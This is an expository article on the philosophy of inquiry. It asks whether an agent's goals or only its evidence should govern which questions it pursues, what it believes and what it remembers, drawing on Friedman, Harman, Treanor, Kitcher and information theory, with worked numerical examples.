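# Pragmatic and purely epistemic criteria for what an agent should learn and store

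## The question: what to look into, what to believe and what to keep

An agent is anything that has goals, takes in information and acts on it, such as a person, an animal, a company or a robot. No agent learns everything it could, and few keep everything they learn. Philosophers, who have mostly discussed belief, have tended to say that a belief should fit the evidence, whatever the believer wants. Decision theorists, who study choice under uncertainty, tend to ask how useful a piece of knowledge would be to the person who has it. Psychologists of memory consider retrieval, since a mind that stored everything would still have to find things again.

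An agent decides which questions to pursue, which answer to accept, and then what to store and in what form. Some of the disagreement comes from treating these decisions as one. A standard that suits one may be quite wrong for another.

### One inquiry, three decisions

In *Zetetic Epistemology*, the philosopher Jane Friedman (2020) gives an everyday case. She is walking along a waterfront and wonders why so many boats have names that begin with "S.S.", but she is busy with her walk and lets the question go. A week later she wins a boat in a contest and has to name it. She searches online and finds that the letters stand for "steam screw", a kind of steamship. Her boat is a canoe, so she decides against the prefix.

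Between the walk and the search, she gained a use for the answer but no new evidence about the letters. That use was a good reason to look them up, but not to accept one answer over another. Suppose she had badly wanted the letters to mean something that would look good on a canoe. By a strict standard of evidence, her wish would not support that reading, and an urgent need for a name would not make a guess any better. So the same person can use her goals to choose what to look into and evidence alone to decide what to believe about it.

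Friedman's story stops there, but it is easy to carry on. With the canoe named, she has little further use for the fact. She could save the page she found, which would be a raw record (observations stored in the form in which they arrived). She could keep the bare fact. She could keep something more general, say that letters in front of a ship's name tend to describe the ship, and that would be a very small model: a compact structure that yields predictions, here about the next odd prefix she meets. Or she could let the whole thing fade. Her evidence about "S.S." is equally good in all four cases, so it cannot by itself tell her which to do. (A rule drawn from one prefix is also a riskier thing to believe, so evidence still matters to the form in which she keeps what she has learned.)

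Friedman describes an inquiry as a timeline on which a person starts to wonder about a question, later begins to work on it, and at some point settles it. In her view, epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief, has focused mostly on the last stage, and in particular on when the evidence is good enough to believe an answer. She explores what rules for the whole inquiry would be like, and calls such rules "zetetic", from a Greek word for being disposed to inquire. Some of them concern method. Someone in the living room who wants to know whether the stove is off can walk to the kitchen. She can also drive to the office, phone a neighbour who has a key, and have the neighbour post her the answer in a letter. Both methods could lead to the same well-founded belief, so we could not tell them apart by assessing only the belief.

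### Two criteria, and a way of combining them

To believe something is to take it as true. Someone who believes that a shop is shut, for example, does not set out for it. Belief in this sense is all or nothing, whereas a credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1 that we can treat as a probability. Someone with a credence of 0.3 in rain thinks rain fairly unlikely but would not be very surprised by it.

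Evidence is information that bears on whether a claim is true. An observation is evidence for a claim when it makes the claim more probable. Suppose an agent's credence that it rained overnight is 0.3, and the pavement would be wet with probability 0.9 if it rained and 0.2 if it didn't (street cleaners might have wet it). The overall probability of a wet pavement is then 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41. Rain accounts for 0.27 of that, so an agent who sees a wet pavement should raise its credence in rain to 0.27 / 0.41, or about 0.66.

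An epistemic criterion is a standard for judging learning and belief by truth, evidence or accuracy alone. For belief, a strict version is called evidentialism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Belief*, this is roughly the position that we must base beliefs always and only on sufficient evidence in our possession. Epistemic criteria can also apply to questions and memories. For example, an agent would be using one if it chose questions by how much uncertainty the answers would remove, regardless of how useful those answers would be.

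A pragmatic criterion is a standard for judging learning and belief by how well they serve the agent's goals. The usual measure is expected utility. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is from the agent's point of view, and the expected utility of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. Suppose carrying an umbrella has a utility of −1 in any weather, getting soaked has a utility of −10, and staying dry without an umbrella has a utility of 0. With a credence of 0.3 in rain, leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.3 × (−10) = −3, so it is better to carry it. With a credence of 0.05, leaving it has an expected utility of −0.5, so it is better to leave it. Because the calculation depends on a credence, even someone who cares only about staying dry needs some standard for credences.

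Using a pragmatic criterion to choose which questions to look into is close to common sense. People look up the weather before a picnic, for example. It is more contentious to use one to decide what to believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts evidentialism with the philosopher William James's view that it is sometimes fine to form a belief without sufficient evidence, even when one knows that one lacks it.

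On the mixed view, an agent chooses its questions by its interests and its answers by the evidence. Balcerak Jackson, DiDomenico and Lota (2022) develop a version of this view in *In Defense of Clutter*. They use Friedman's word "junk" for a question whose answer would serve none of a person's interests at the time, and they propose that a person ought not to ask or consider junk questions. They offer this rule in place of a ban on pointless beliefs, and it does not limit what to believe once a question has come up. Suppose someone believes, on good evidence, that it will rain, and that if it rains her neighbour will bring an umbrella to work. She has no interest in whether the neighbour will bring one, so she would do better not to ask. But if the question does occur to her, she does nothing wrong in accepting the answer, which follows at once from what she already believes. The "ought"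 is mild, like the one in "you ought to arrive ten minutes before the meeting", where someone who arrives on the hour is open to criticism but is not late.

In this debate, "interest" covers anything an agent wants, values or is curious about that an answer could serve. Curiosity alone is therefore enough to keep a question from being junk. Friedman's question about boats came at a bad time, during the walk, but it was not junk. Balcerak Jackson and colleagues distinguish being discerning, which is asking questions worth asking, from being timely, which is asking them in the right circumstances.

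Philosophers also disagree about whether to call the norms of inquiry "epistemic." On the traditional view, as *Inquiry and the epistemic* describes it, epistemic norms govern belief and zetetic norms govern inquiry. Friedman is tempted to count both as epistemic, because both are rules for someone trying to know more and understand better. Falbo (2023), in *Should Epistemology Take the Zetetic Turn?*, holds that the norms of inquiry are most plausibly practical. Under either label, even if we keep "epistemic" for standards of truth, evidence and accuracy, we still have to ask how much an agent's goals should count in deciding what to look into, what to believe and what to keep.

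### Why an agent has to choose at all

An agent has to choose which questions to pursue and what to keep mostly because resources are scarce, and attention is the clearest example. Friedman (2024), in *Inquiry in Epistemology*, describes an ordinary morning as a series of small inquiries into what time it is, when she is free for meetings, whether there is any tea left and whether she can fit in a run. A person has many more open questions than she can work on, and in her earlier paper Friedman finds a bottleneck at the point where active work begins. She thinks that which questions should get through depends on many factors, including how curious the person is, how badly she needs to know, how likely she is to get an answer and how hard it would be to get, but she gives no formula for weighing them.

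Idle learning uses up attention as well. In another of Friedman's examples, she phones someone to ask what "S.S." stands for, gets distracted by a pigeon on the bench beside her, and misses the answer. She has learned several true things about the pigeon, on excellent evidence, but not what she called to find out.

An agent can also do only so much thinking. Suppose its beliefs involve 300 separate yes-or-no questions, and it wants to check by brute force whether those beliefs are consistent. It might have to go through all 2^300 combinations of answers, or about 2 × 10^90, which is more than the usual estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe. Cleverer methods exist, but no known method is fast in every case. So an agent will never draw all the consequences of the evidence it already has, and must choose which ones to work out.

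Storage space may be the least pressing limit on human memory. Balcerak Jackson and colleagues doubt that it is scarce enough to worry about, and think the speed and accuracy of processing are a more serious concern. Michaelian (2010), in *The Epistemology of Forgetting*, draws on psychological work that supports this doubt. Information that has settled into long-term memory seems to stay there more or less permanently, but people lose access to it. They relearn forgotten items faster than new ones, and the right cue often brings such items back. Michaelian distinguishes this loss of access from never storing something in the first place, which is what happens to most of what passes through a mind.

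Schooler's *How Forgetting Aids Homo Ignorans* uses a framework called the rational analysis of memory to work out when a memory is worth retrieving. Let C be the energy and time it takes to retrieve a memory, G the gain if the memory proves useful, and P the probability that it is relevant to what the person is doing. The expected utility of retrieving it is PG − C. An efficient memory system would go through its memories from the highest expected utility down, and stop when PG fell below C. If G is 10 and C is 1, a memory with a 30% chance of being relevant is worth retrieving (3 − 1 = 2), but one with a 5% chance is not (0.5 − 1 = −0.5).

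The system has to estimate P before it looks. In Schooler's simplified model, it does so partly from present cues and partly from past use. The past-use part is L ln F − D ln R, where F is the number of times the memory has been in mind, R is the time since it last was, and L and D are rates of learning and decay. In Schooler's example, someone has come across the name of the South African town of Tembisa eight times, most recently 90 days ago. If L is 1 and D is 0.2, the name's activation is ln 8 − 0.2 × ln 90, or about 1.2, which is below the threshold of 1.5 that Schooler assumes for recognizing a name. Without decay, the activation would be 2.1 and the person would recognize it. This criterion for access is pragmatic. The formula does not include truth, although a false memory would presumably bring less gain.

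Both Michaelian and Schooler discuss a woman known as AJ, whose memory seems to do very little of this filtering. Given a date since her childhood, she can say what happened to her that day. Each memory sets off another, which she has compared to a film that never stops. Yet she needed notes to organize her day and forgot which of her five keys fitted which lock. Her single case does not prove that the abundance of memories caused these lapses.

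An agent with unlimited attention, computation and storage, and with effortless retrieval, would escape most of this. It could work on every open question at once and draw every consequence of what it knew. It could keep every raw record and build models from them as needed. It would not need to forget, a point Michaelian mentions but sets aside because his subject is human memory as it is actually organized. But the agent would still have only the evidence that had reached it, and it would need a standard for what to believe on that evidence. It would also have to make some choices about what to look into, because some experiments rule out others. For example, a match struck to see whether it lights can't also be kept intact for a different test. And the agent would face, as much as anyone, the question of whether it may believe more than the evidence supports because the belief does it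 good, since that question has little to do with scarcity.

### Measuring information

How much an agent learns or stores can be measured in bits. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely, such as whether a fair coin landed heads. Suppose a key is equally likely to be in any of eight boxes. Asking whether it is in the first four leaves four boxes, and two more questions that each halve the options leave one. Identifying one of eight equally likely options therefore takes 3 bits, and in general identifying one of n takes log₂ n bits.

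Entropy measures uncertainty in bits, whether or not the options are equally likely. For options with probabilities p, it is H = −Σ p log₂ p. If the key is in the hall with probability 1/2, and in the kitchen or the car with probability 1/4 each, the entropy is 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/4 × 2 = 1.5 bits. This is also the average number of questions needed by someone who asks about the hall first, because half the time one question is enough and otherwise it takes two. Once she knows where the key is, the entropy is 0.

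Mutual information is the number of bits that one thing's state reveals about another's. It equals the entropy of the first minus the entropy that remains, on average, once the second is known: I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y). Suppose the eight boxes in the earlier example are numbered, and a note gives only whether the key's box has an even number. The note leaves four possible boxes, or 2 bits, so the mutual information between the note and the key's location is 3 − 2 = 1 bit. The mutual information between last week's lottery numbers and the key's location is 0.

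All of these quantities depend only on probabilities. If a driver thinks the bridge ahead is as likely to hold as not, finding out whether it will hold gives her 1 bit, the same as finding out whether a stranger's coin landed heads. If she wanted only to reduce her entropy, she would have no reason to ask about the bridge first, even though a wrong answer about the bridge could kill her and a wrong answer about the coin would do her no harm.

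## Truth as the aim of inquiry, and the trouble with trivial truths

Some questions seem better than others even when nothing practical depends on them. Most people would rather know how stars form than how far apart two particular grains of sand are, though they will never use either answer. This preference is a problem for a traditional account of inquiry, on which the aim is simply to believe what is true and not what is false.

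### The truth goal

Philosophers call that aim the truth goal. It is a standard of success rather than a description of people's motives. Someone may look things up to win a bet or impress her friends, but on this account she still does well as an inquirer to the extent that she ends up with truths and without errors.

Most philosophers divide the aim of truth into two goals, knowing the truth and avoiding error. Nick Treanor's *The Proper Work of the Intellect* traces the division to William James, who insisted that these are separate laws. Someone who believed nothing would make no errors but would also know nothing. Treanor also discusses Wayne Riggs's comparison of two factory inspectors. In a year, one lets out a single working widget and no defective ones, while the other lets out 90,000 working widgets and 10,000 defective ones. Which inspector did better depends on how much defects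 matter to the company. Similarly, the truth goal does not seem to settle how many errors we should risk for the sake of more truths. Riggs thinks we might have to look elsewhere for the answer, perhaps to our practical interests. If so, a pragmatic criterion would help determine what we should believe.

### The argument from trivial truths

The argument against truth as the sole aim is short:

1. All truths are equally true, so if inquiry aimed only at truth, it would aim equally at every truth.
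2. Inquiry does not aim equally at every truth. It is better, just as a matter of knowledge, to learn that stars form when massive clouds of molecular hydrogen collapse under gravity than to learn the distance between two grains of sand.
3. So inquiry aims at something more than truth, such as significant or important truth.

*Trivial Truths and the Aim of Inquiry* (Treanor 2012) collects several versions of this problem. Michael DePaul compares a well-established scientific theory and its evidence with an equal number of justified true beliefs about simple sums and his own stream of consciousness. He suspects that most of us would call the theory epistemically better. William Alston reports the common complaint that if we only wanted to multiply truths, we could do no better than memorize telephone directories. He therefore limits the aim to truths about matters "of interest or importance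 to us." Susan Haack divides the aim into truth and interest, and notes that the two can conflict because truths are much easier to get if one accepts trivial ones.

DePaul's case and Alston's need different answers. DePaul compares sets containing the same number of truths and asks which is better. Alston's telephone directory raises a problem about quantity, since even if each number were worth very little, a patient person could learn a great many of them.

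### Are some truths more truth than others?

Treanor's reply begins with a man called Affan, who has a daughter and a son. It is better to know that he has both than to know only that he has a daughter. Nobody would conclude from this that inquiry aims at something besides truth, because "Affan has a daughter and a son" contains more truth than "Affan has a daughter", even though the two sentences are equally true.

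Affan's case is easy because the word "and" shows that the sentence makes more than one claim. Treanor argues that grammar usually hides how much a sentence says. The sentence about sand looks like a single truth, but it says that x is a grain of sand, that y is a grain of sand, and that they are a certain distance apart. Bertrand Russell made a similar point about "Socrates is dead", which he took to combine the claims that Socrates was alive and that he is not alive now. Treanor compares counting sentences to measuring whisky by the number of swigs, and adds that sentences vary far more in size than swigs do.

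So the argument's first premise fails, because all truths can be equally true without being equal amounts of truth. *The Measure of Knowledge* (Treanor 2013) makes the comparison with gold mining. Every speck of gold dust is fully gold, but miners prefer nuggets because they contain more gold. Nobody infers from this preference that miners want something other than gold.

This shows that the argument has a gap. To show that the truth about stars is the larger truth, Treanor also needs a way to measure truth.

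### From counting to similarity

Treanor has several objections to the obvious method, which is to break sentences down into their smallest parts and count those. If there are infinitely many truths, someone who learns a hundred still has infinitely many left to learn, so by counting she is just as ignorant as before. There is also no clear unit. "Mark is a bachelor" seems to contain three truths (he is adult, male and unmarried), and "it is raining" seems to contain one. But "there is precipitation" conveys less than "it is raining", so it would have to count as less than one truth.

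Even if we could count truths, Treanor thinks the count would give the wrong result. He imagines Smith, who learns everything in the *Encyclopedia Britannica*, and Jones, who spends his life in a windowless room, pulling out a tape measure over and over and remembering each reading. Jones knows, for example, that on the 18,756,391st pull the tape read between 55 and 56 inches. Treanor stipulates that Jones learns at least one of these truths for every basic truth that Smith learns, yet Smith still seems to know far more.

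Treanor next considers possible worlds, or complete ways things could have been. We might measure someone's knowledge by how close the actual world is to the most remote world compatible with what she knows. Learning that there are electrons would then count for more than learning that a shirt has an even number of threads, because a world without electrons is very unlike ours. But a mathematical truth holds in every possible world, so by this measure a mathematician who proved a theorem would learn nothing.

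Treanor settles on the similarity between the world and a person's picture of it. Suppose three robots try to copy a cubic mile around the summit of Chimborazo in Ecuador. The first produces something like a deflating football. The second gets the shapes right but uses the wrong kind of rock, mayonnaise for the glaciers and water for the air. The third makes the mountain a millimetre too low. The third robot should win, but counting shared properties can't explain why, because any two objects share infinitely many, such as being more than 1 second old or more than 1.1 seconds old. Some properties matter more to similarity than others. Two oranges are more alike in both being citrus fruits than in both not being Jupiter. Treanor would rank the robots in the same order if they had formed beliefs about the mountain instead of building copies.

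He also thinks that similarity turns James's two laws back into one goal, since true beliefs make the picture more like the world and false beliefs make it less so. This could work if similarity came in units. Suppose a belief would add 2 units if true and subtract 6 if false. Holding it would raise expected similarity whenever its probability was above 0.75, and we would not need a company's policy on defects. But Treanor asks only for a ranking of who knows more, and a ranking does not measure how large a loss is compared with a gain.

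The telephone directory is also a harder case for Treanor than DePaul's example. Enough trivial truths might add up to more than a law of nature, just as a miner offered a ton of gold dust for free should take it over a nugget. Treanor's verdict on Jones implies that they don't. That is plausible, since another tape reading hardly changes Jones's picture of the world, but it assumes something about how similarity adds up. Treanor grants that nobody has a good theory of similarity, and presents his proposal as reducing one problem to another that philosophy already has.

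### Telephone numbers in bits

Claude Shannon's measure of information in bits is at least well defined. A random seven-digit telephone number has 10 million equally likely values, so learning it provides log₂ 10,000,000, or about 23.3 bits. A directory of 100,000 such numbers therefore holds about 2.3 million bits. A physicist who has narrowed a law down to eight equally likely candidates gains 3 bits when she learns which is right. If she had given the correct law only a one-in-a-million chance, she would gain about 20 bits, still less than she would get from one telephone number. If we instead measure the text of the law, a 200-character sentence takes up only 1,600 bits at 8 bits per character.

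Treanor's *Truth and Epistemic Value* contrasts a telephone number with a general truth about the atoms that make up all ordinary matter. Measuring information in bits supports his claim that two true sentences can differ in how much content they have. But the telephone number can contain more bits than the general truth, so the measure does not vindicate his view that the significant truth is the larger one. An agent that sought only bits would read random digits forever, a problem familiar to designers of novelty-seeking machines.

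The mutual information between a law and everything else cannot exceed the initial uncertainty about the law, however many observations the law predicts. Suppose the eight candidate laws predict eight different readings in each of 1,000 experiments. Before the physicist knows the law, she is uncertain about each reading by 3 bits, and afterwards she can predict them all. Adding up the experiments separately gives 3,000 bits, but Shannon's measure for all the readings together is only 3 bits, because any one reading would identify the law and so determine the rest.

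If we still add the experiments separately, as a measure of the law's reach, we have to choose which questions to include. From the directory we can also work out, for each pair of listed numbers, whether their last digits add up to an even number. That is about 5 billion yes-or-no questions, each worth 1 bit. The law scores higher only if we leave out most questions of this kind, and information theory gives no reason to do so.

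A measure that ranked the law above the directory would therefore have to give more weight to some subjects than to others. Treanor bases the weights on what metaphysicians call natural properties, the ones that make the things sharing them really resemble each other. Being negatively charged is a natural property, for example, while being either negatively charged or a citrus fruit is much less natural.

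In *Perspectivalism about knowledge and error*, Treanor (2019) himself raises a serious worry about this. Nelson Goodman had argued that any two things have equally many properties in common, and that we can't measure similarity by counting only the important ones either, because importance changes with context and interest. If Goodman is right, interests affect how much a person knows as well as which knowledge is worth more. Treanor hopes to avoid this conclusion, and points out that electrons would presumably still resemble one another in a world without people. But he only outlines this argument, and his main aim is to set out the threat. Reuben Sass argues that significance explains differences in the value of true beliefs better than naturalness does, and that the value of significance derives entirely from the value of truth.

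### Significance and interests

The main rival view is that significance depends on what people care about. Philip Kitcher once thought that science had an objective standard of significance. According to *Science and the Common Good* (2002), his book *Science, Truth, and Democracy* departed from his earlier views mainly by giving up a single standard.

Magnus (2008), in *Regarding scientific significance*, explains Kitcher's later account, which uses graphs to show how questions inherit significance from other questions. Before anyone had found the bacterium that causes syphilis, researchers studied how cases varied with climate and season. This was worth knowing because it might have been a clue to the cause, which mattered for treatment and so for health. Once researchers identified the bacterium, the question lost its significance, although its answer was still true.

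Some questions must matter without inheriting their significance from other questions. Kitcher thinks some of these matter because of their practical uses, but not all. A child looking at a fossil *Tyrannosaurus* wants to know what dinosaurs were like, but has no practical use for the answer. Kitcher attributes such questions to natural curiosity, which he explains partly by human capacities and partly by culture.

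Magnus also explains why it is hard to define significance without appealing to interests. A truth is not significant merely because it leads to further truths, since speeding up the cataloguing of trivia does not make a discovery important. The further truths would have to be significant too, and we would still need to explain what makes them so.

This account deals easily with the telephone directory, because hardly anyone wants to know everyone's number. But it also implies that if a community cared deeply about the spacing of sand grains and not at all about stars, sand would be the more significant subject for them. Kitcher refines people's preferences by imagining that they learn about each other's aims, hear from experts which projects could serve those aims, and vote on a research agenda. Even so, a well-informed community could vote for sand. Its vote would decide only which question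 to study, since Kitcher is a realist about truth and the distances between the grains would not depend on anyone's interest in them.

### Is curiosity a practical interest?

Alvin Goldman lists curiosity and practical concerns as separate sources of our interest in information. Grimm (2008), in *Epistemic Goals and Epistemic Values*, compares curiosity to thirst. A drink seems good in itself when we are thirsty, and an answer can seem good in the same way when we are curious. Curiosity can also seem to have no limits, as if a truly curious person would want to know everything.

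Michael Lynch holds a similar view about the value of truth. He grants that many true beliefs are not worth having, all things considered, but thinks it is good, other things being equal, to believe "even the most trivial truth." He is addressing whether some truths are not worth knowing at all, which is a different question from the one about stars and sand. Someone could agree with Lynch that every truth has some value and still think that the truth about stars has more. Treanor sets Lynch's question aside, but finds the claim that some truths have no value at all much less persuasive when it is about purely epistemic value, which other considerations can outweigh.

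Grimm disagrees with Lynch. Suppose you sit down in a library, see a sheet of paper face down on the desk, and turn it over out of curiosity. If you were simply attracted to truth, you could just as well have counted the 53 specks of dust on the desk. Lynch could reply that the paper has other attractions, and that counting the dust would eventually be worthwhile if we had unlimited time. Grimm answers that immortality would be dreary if counting dust ever became worth doing for purely intellectual reasons. He relies on how unappealing the count seems, which he calls the best evidence we have. But it is hard to tell by intuition whether something has no value or only a tiny amount. The difference matters little to a person with limited time, because almost anything else is more worth doing than counting dust.

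Grimm (2011) asks in *What Is Interesting?* what makes a question interesting from an epistemic point of view. The answer affects how we should classify curiosity. Under an epistemic criterion, two people with the same evidence can't be required to pursue different questions just because one is curious about beetles and the other about bells. So curiosity works like any other interest when we choose questions, which is why it is enough to keep a question from being junk in Friedman's sense. It differs from most practical interests in what satisfies it. A driver who only wants to cross the river can be content with a lucky guess about the bridge, or with no belief about it if there is a ferry. Someone who is curious about whether the bridge will hold wants the true answer even if there is a ferry.

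Kitcher observes that we expect others to see the point of certain questions, and say that those who don't lack natural curiosity. This sounds like a criticism, and if it is fair, there may be things people ought to be curious about, whatever they want. Treanor's natural properties might explain why, if he can defend them against Goodman. Kitcher himself attributes the expectation to our shared capacities and cultures.

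## Whether one should avoid pointless beliefs

Suppose a reliable friend tells you, unprompted, that two grains of sand are 3 millimetres apart. You have good evidence for this but no use for it. Some philosophers think you should not believe it, because you could put your mind to better use. If they are right, a pragmatic criterion applies to what you believe as well as to which questions you pursue. Two people could then have the same evidence, but only the one with a use for the answer would be allowed to believe it.

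### Harman's clutter principle

The principle that "one should not clutter one's mind with trivialities" comes from Gilbert Harman's *Change in View* (1986), a book about how people should revise their beliefs and intentions. Harman's reason is that people have limited mental resources and ought not to waste them. Feldman's (1989) review of the book lists this principle alongside an "Interest Condition", under which people should add a new belief only if they are interested in whether it is true.

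Harman uses the principle to argue against logical closure, the view that we ought to believe everything that follows logically from what we already believe. If the shop is shut, it follows that the shop is shut or Paris is in Peru, and we could replace the second half with any other claim to get infinitely many more consequences. Harman thinks people should not try to believe all of these, which would be impossible anyway.

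A more modest rule would require us to believe only the obvious consequences of what we believe. Harman objects that any proof can consist entirely of obvious steps, so the modest rule turns into the full one. Feldman finds a gap in this argument. Suppose P obviously implies Q, and Q obviously implies R, but P doesn't obviously imply R. Someone who believes P ought to believe Q, but the rule requires her to believe R only once she believes Q, and she may not believe Q yet. Feldman is right about the logic, but someone who obeyed the rule at every step would still reach R, and then whatever followed obviously from R. Each of the "or" sentences about the shop is also only one obvious step away, so even the modest rule would require endless trivial beliefs.

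But Harman can reject these rules without banning trivial beliefs. He needs only the claim that people *may* leave out some consequences of what they believe, not that they must. Friedman (2020), in *The Epistemic and the Zetetic*, mentions a permissive view of this kind, defended by Mark Nelson, on which evidence sometimes permits belief but never requires it. On that view, nobody has to believe that either the shop is shut or Paris is in Peru, and nobody does anything wrong by believing it.

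Feldman also complains that Harman never makes clear what goal his "should" serves. If an employer rewarded trivial beliefs, an employee might do well to collect them. Millgram (1991), in *Harman's hardness arguments*, criticizes a wider pattern in the book, in which Harman compares two methods of revising beliefs, finds one too hard, and concludes that the other must be the rational one. Millgram calls these arguments an object lesson in the pitfalls of such reasoning. One danger is that the easier method might be bad too.

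Harman also applies the principle to what people should remember. Some theories require us to remember our original reasons for each belief and to give up beliefs whose reasons we have forgotten. Harman thinks this would fill our minds with information we don't need. He thinks we can keep a belief until we positively believe that our reasons for it were no good.

Feldman replies that someone who has lost her original reasons for a belief often has new ones. He no longer knew how he had learned that Mario Cuomo was governor of New York, but he knew that his beliefs about prominent politicians were generally right and that nobody had recently corrected him when he mentioned the governor. He would consider his belief that it will be sunny for next Sunday's picnic unjustified if he had neither a forecast nor a track record of being right about the weather. So an agent can discard its original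 evidence and still meet an epistemic criterion, as long as it keeps some idea of how reliable its memory is on the subject.

### From clutter to interests

In 2018 Friedman drew a much more radical conclusion from Harman's principle. As Balcerak Jackson and colleagues present her argument, she first extends the word "junk" from questions to claims. A claim is junk for someone at a given time if settling the corresponding yes-or-no question would serve none of that person's interests. So if "it will rain in Miami" is junk for someone, "it will not rain in Miami" is junk too, and both stop being junk if that person books a trip there.

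In outline, the argument runs as follows:

1. If a claim is junk for someone at a time, she must not believe it at that time.
2. A claim can be junk for someone however good her evidence for it is.
3. Under a purely evidential norm, she would be required, or at least free, to believe any claim for which she had good enough evidence, junk or not.
4. No principle that conflicts with premise 1 is a genuine norm of belief.
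5. So there are no genuine norms that are purely evidential. Evidence alone neither requires nor permits belief.

Friedman concludes that a genuine norm would combine a person's interests with the usual epistemic considerations, so someone who badly wanted an answer would still need evidence for it. James relaxed the demand for evidence in some cases, whereas Friedman's argument adds another demand, which even a very well-supported belief can fail to meet.

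Premise 4 treats the ban on junk as a test that every other norm has to pass. Friedman also considers treating it as one norm among others, which already takes the evidence into account and outweighs it. The argument then no longer needs Premise 4, and its conclusion is weaker. Good evidence would still permit belief, and might even require it, but a person's lack of interest would regularly override it. On both readings, someone with no interest in Miami's weather must not believe that it will rain there. But only the second reading leaves us a purely epistemic criterion for belief, and we would often have to set it aside.

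Premise 1 looks too strong if there are moral reasons for belief, as Balcerak Jackson and colleagues mention in a note. A landlord might care nothing for his tenants and lose nothing if they came to harm. The question of whether their boiler is leaking gas would then be junk for him, so under premise 1 he must not believe that it is, even while he listens to the alarm. We could count the tenants' safety among his interests, but then "interest" would no longer mean something that he wants, values or is curious about.

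### A stove, an umbrella and a book about birds

Balcerak Jackson and colleagues' main objection begins with an ambiguity in premise 1. The premise could be a state norm, about which beliefs a person has, or a process norm, about which beliefs she forms.

They reject the state norm with the case of an old stove. Someone knows that one of her burners runs a little hot, which helps her cook well and avoid fires. A few years later she has a new stove in a new home but still remembers the old burner. The belief no longer serves any of her interests, so under the state norm she ought not to have it. But there seems to be nothing wrong with her, and we might even praise her memory.

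A process norm would allow her to keep that belief, because she formed it when it was useful. But it would also forbid someone from concluding that her neighbour will bring an umbrella to work, even when the question has come up and the answer follows at once from what she already believes. Balcerak Jackson and colleagues find this very hard to accept. Under a looser version of the norm, she could either not form the belief or first come to care about the umbrella and then follow her evidence. They think this is no better, because having good evidence about the umbrella doesn't give her a reason to care about it.

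In another of their cases, someone learns that a large sum of money is hidden nearby and that the instructions for finding it are somewhere in her library's copy of a book of bird trivia. She can't find them by skimming, so she has to read closely, and she comes to believe many things about birds that are junk for her. The process norm rules out all these beliefs, even though she has to read the sentences to get the money. To obey the norm, she would have to understand the sentences without believing them, despite trusting the book. That would presumably take more effort than believing them, so she would be worse off obeying the norm than having the junk beliefs.

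Balcerak Jackson and colleagues prefer a rule that covers asking and considering questions. Under this rule, a reader does nothing wrong by believing what she reads or remembering it later. She goes wrong only if she stops to wonder, say, whether barnacle geese lay more eggs a year than northern shovelers. In an undergraduate thesis, *An Informationally Novel Sense of Triviality for Harman's Clutter Principle*, Rasmussen (2026) objects that moving the principle from belief to inquiry weakens Harman's argument against closure, and proposes that a consequence is trivial when it adds too little new information.

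The rule about asking also has an awkward case, in which a troll guards the instructions and will show them only to someone who considers the question about the geese. Intuitively she ought to consider it, though the answer would be useless to her. Balcerak Jackson and colleagues compare this to an offer of a million dollars to believe something, and are not sure what to say about either case. But the cases seem different. A bribe is a strange reason to believe something because it has no bearing on whether the belief is true. The objection to junk questions was that they waste time and energy, but considering this one makes her rich. If the norms of inquiry are practical, as Falbo holds, we can judge a question by all the consequences of asking it, including those of the answer.

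### Does asking make a question interesting?

A defender of the ban on junk beliefs could reply that a person who asks about her neighbour's umbrella must be interested in it, so the belief would not be junk and the ban would allow it. Balcerak Jackson and colleagues agree that people usually ask questions out of some interest. But a question can come to mind by accident. Someone may overhear the neighbour's name on a crowded bus, or her thoughts may wander while she walks the dog. Or another neighbour, who lost an umbrella two months ago, may pester her about it on the pavement.

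The defender could reply that considering a question is a way of being interested in it. Balcerak Jackson and colleagues don't dispute this use of the word, but they point out that the ban would then have almost no effect, because anyone who wanted to believe a useless truth would only have to ask about it first. The belief would be just as much a waste of time. Friedman's argument needs a stronger notion of interest, on which some questions are junk even for people who consider them.

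Asking and caring are still somewhat connected. Drucker (2019), in *Questioning Epistemic Requirements*, argues that to have a question is to want to know the answer. It would be very odd to say "I have a question: where did you get that hat? But I don't care to know." Having a question in this sense takes more than having it cross your mind, so Drucker's claim does not imply that the dog-walker is interested in umbrellas.

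Drucker uses the idea to explain when people have to draw conclusions. In his example, Helena believes that anyone who likes the film director Mizoguchi also likes Kurosawa. While rushing for a train, she overhears a stranger say that he likes Mizoguchi. She doesn't have to conclude that he likes Kurosawa, but it seems that she should if she cared whether he did. Many philosophers deal with such cases by requiring people to draw only the conclusions they care about. Drucker thinks this is ad hoc and makes epistemic obligations depend too much on interests. On his view, people have to draw only conclusions that are live options for them, and their options depend largely on the questions they have. Helena has no question about the stranger's taste, so she doesn't need to assess the conclusion.

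This is close to Balcerak Jackson and colleagues' view, because interests affect belief only by way of questions. But Drucker also thinks that people can be epistemically obliged to have a question. If someone knows of a serious problem for a theory that many of his other views depend on, he ought to wonder how to solve it. And someone who is about to form a belief should ask whether her evidence supports something similar even better. If she is about to conclude that a dog is a labrador, for example, she should consider whether it is a golden retriever. So people can't choose their questions by their interests alone, at least once they have beliefs to maintain.

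### Counting the windows of the Chrysler Building

Friedman's 2020 paper gives a different argument, which doesn't depend on any belief being pointless. She imagines that she is in the window business and urgently needs to know how many windows the Chrysler Building has. She stands outside Grand Central Station and counts them, which takes an hour of concentration. In that hour she could learn a great deal about the people around her, or work out the time in Shanghai or whether she has jogged more than ten thousand miles in her life. If she passed someone walking a dog on her way there, she could spend the hour concluding that he was not walking a peacock or a polar bear. To get the count right, she has to forgo nearly all of this.

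Friedman thinks that the case brings two plausible norms into conflict:

- If someone wants to figure out the answer to a question, she ought to take the necessary means to figuring it out.
- If someone has excellent evidence for a claim, she may come to believe it.

She has to concentrate to finish the count, and after a certain point she can't do that and also form beliefs about the commuters. If someone ought to do one thing and can't do another together with it, she isn't permitted to do the other. So she isn't permitted to form those beliefs, yet the evidential norm permits her to. If we strengthen that norm, so that she *ought* to believe whatever she has excellent evidence for, she has two duties and can't fulfil both. Friedman doesn't think switching to norms about states helps much, because the counter would then be permitted to have beliefs about the commuters but not to acquire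 them.

Friedman says explicitly that this is not a clutter argument. The counter could want and need the information about the commuters. Even someone for whom no information was trivial would have the same problem, because she couldn't do everything at once.

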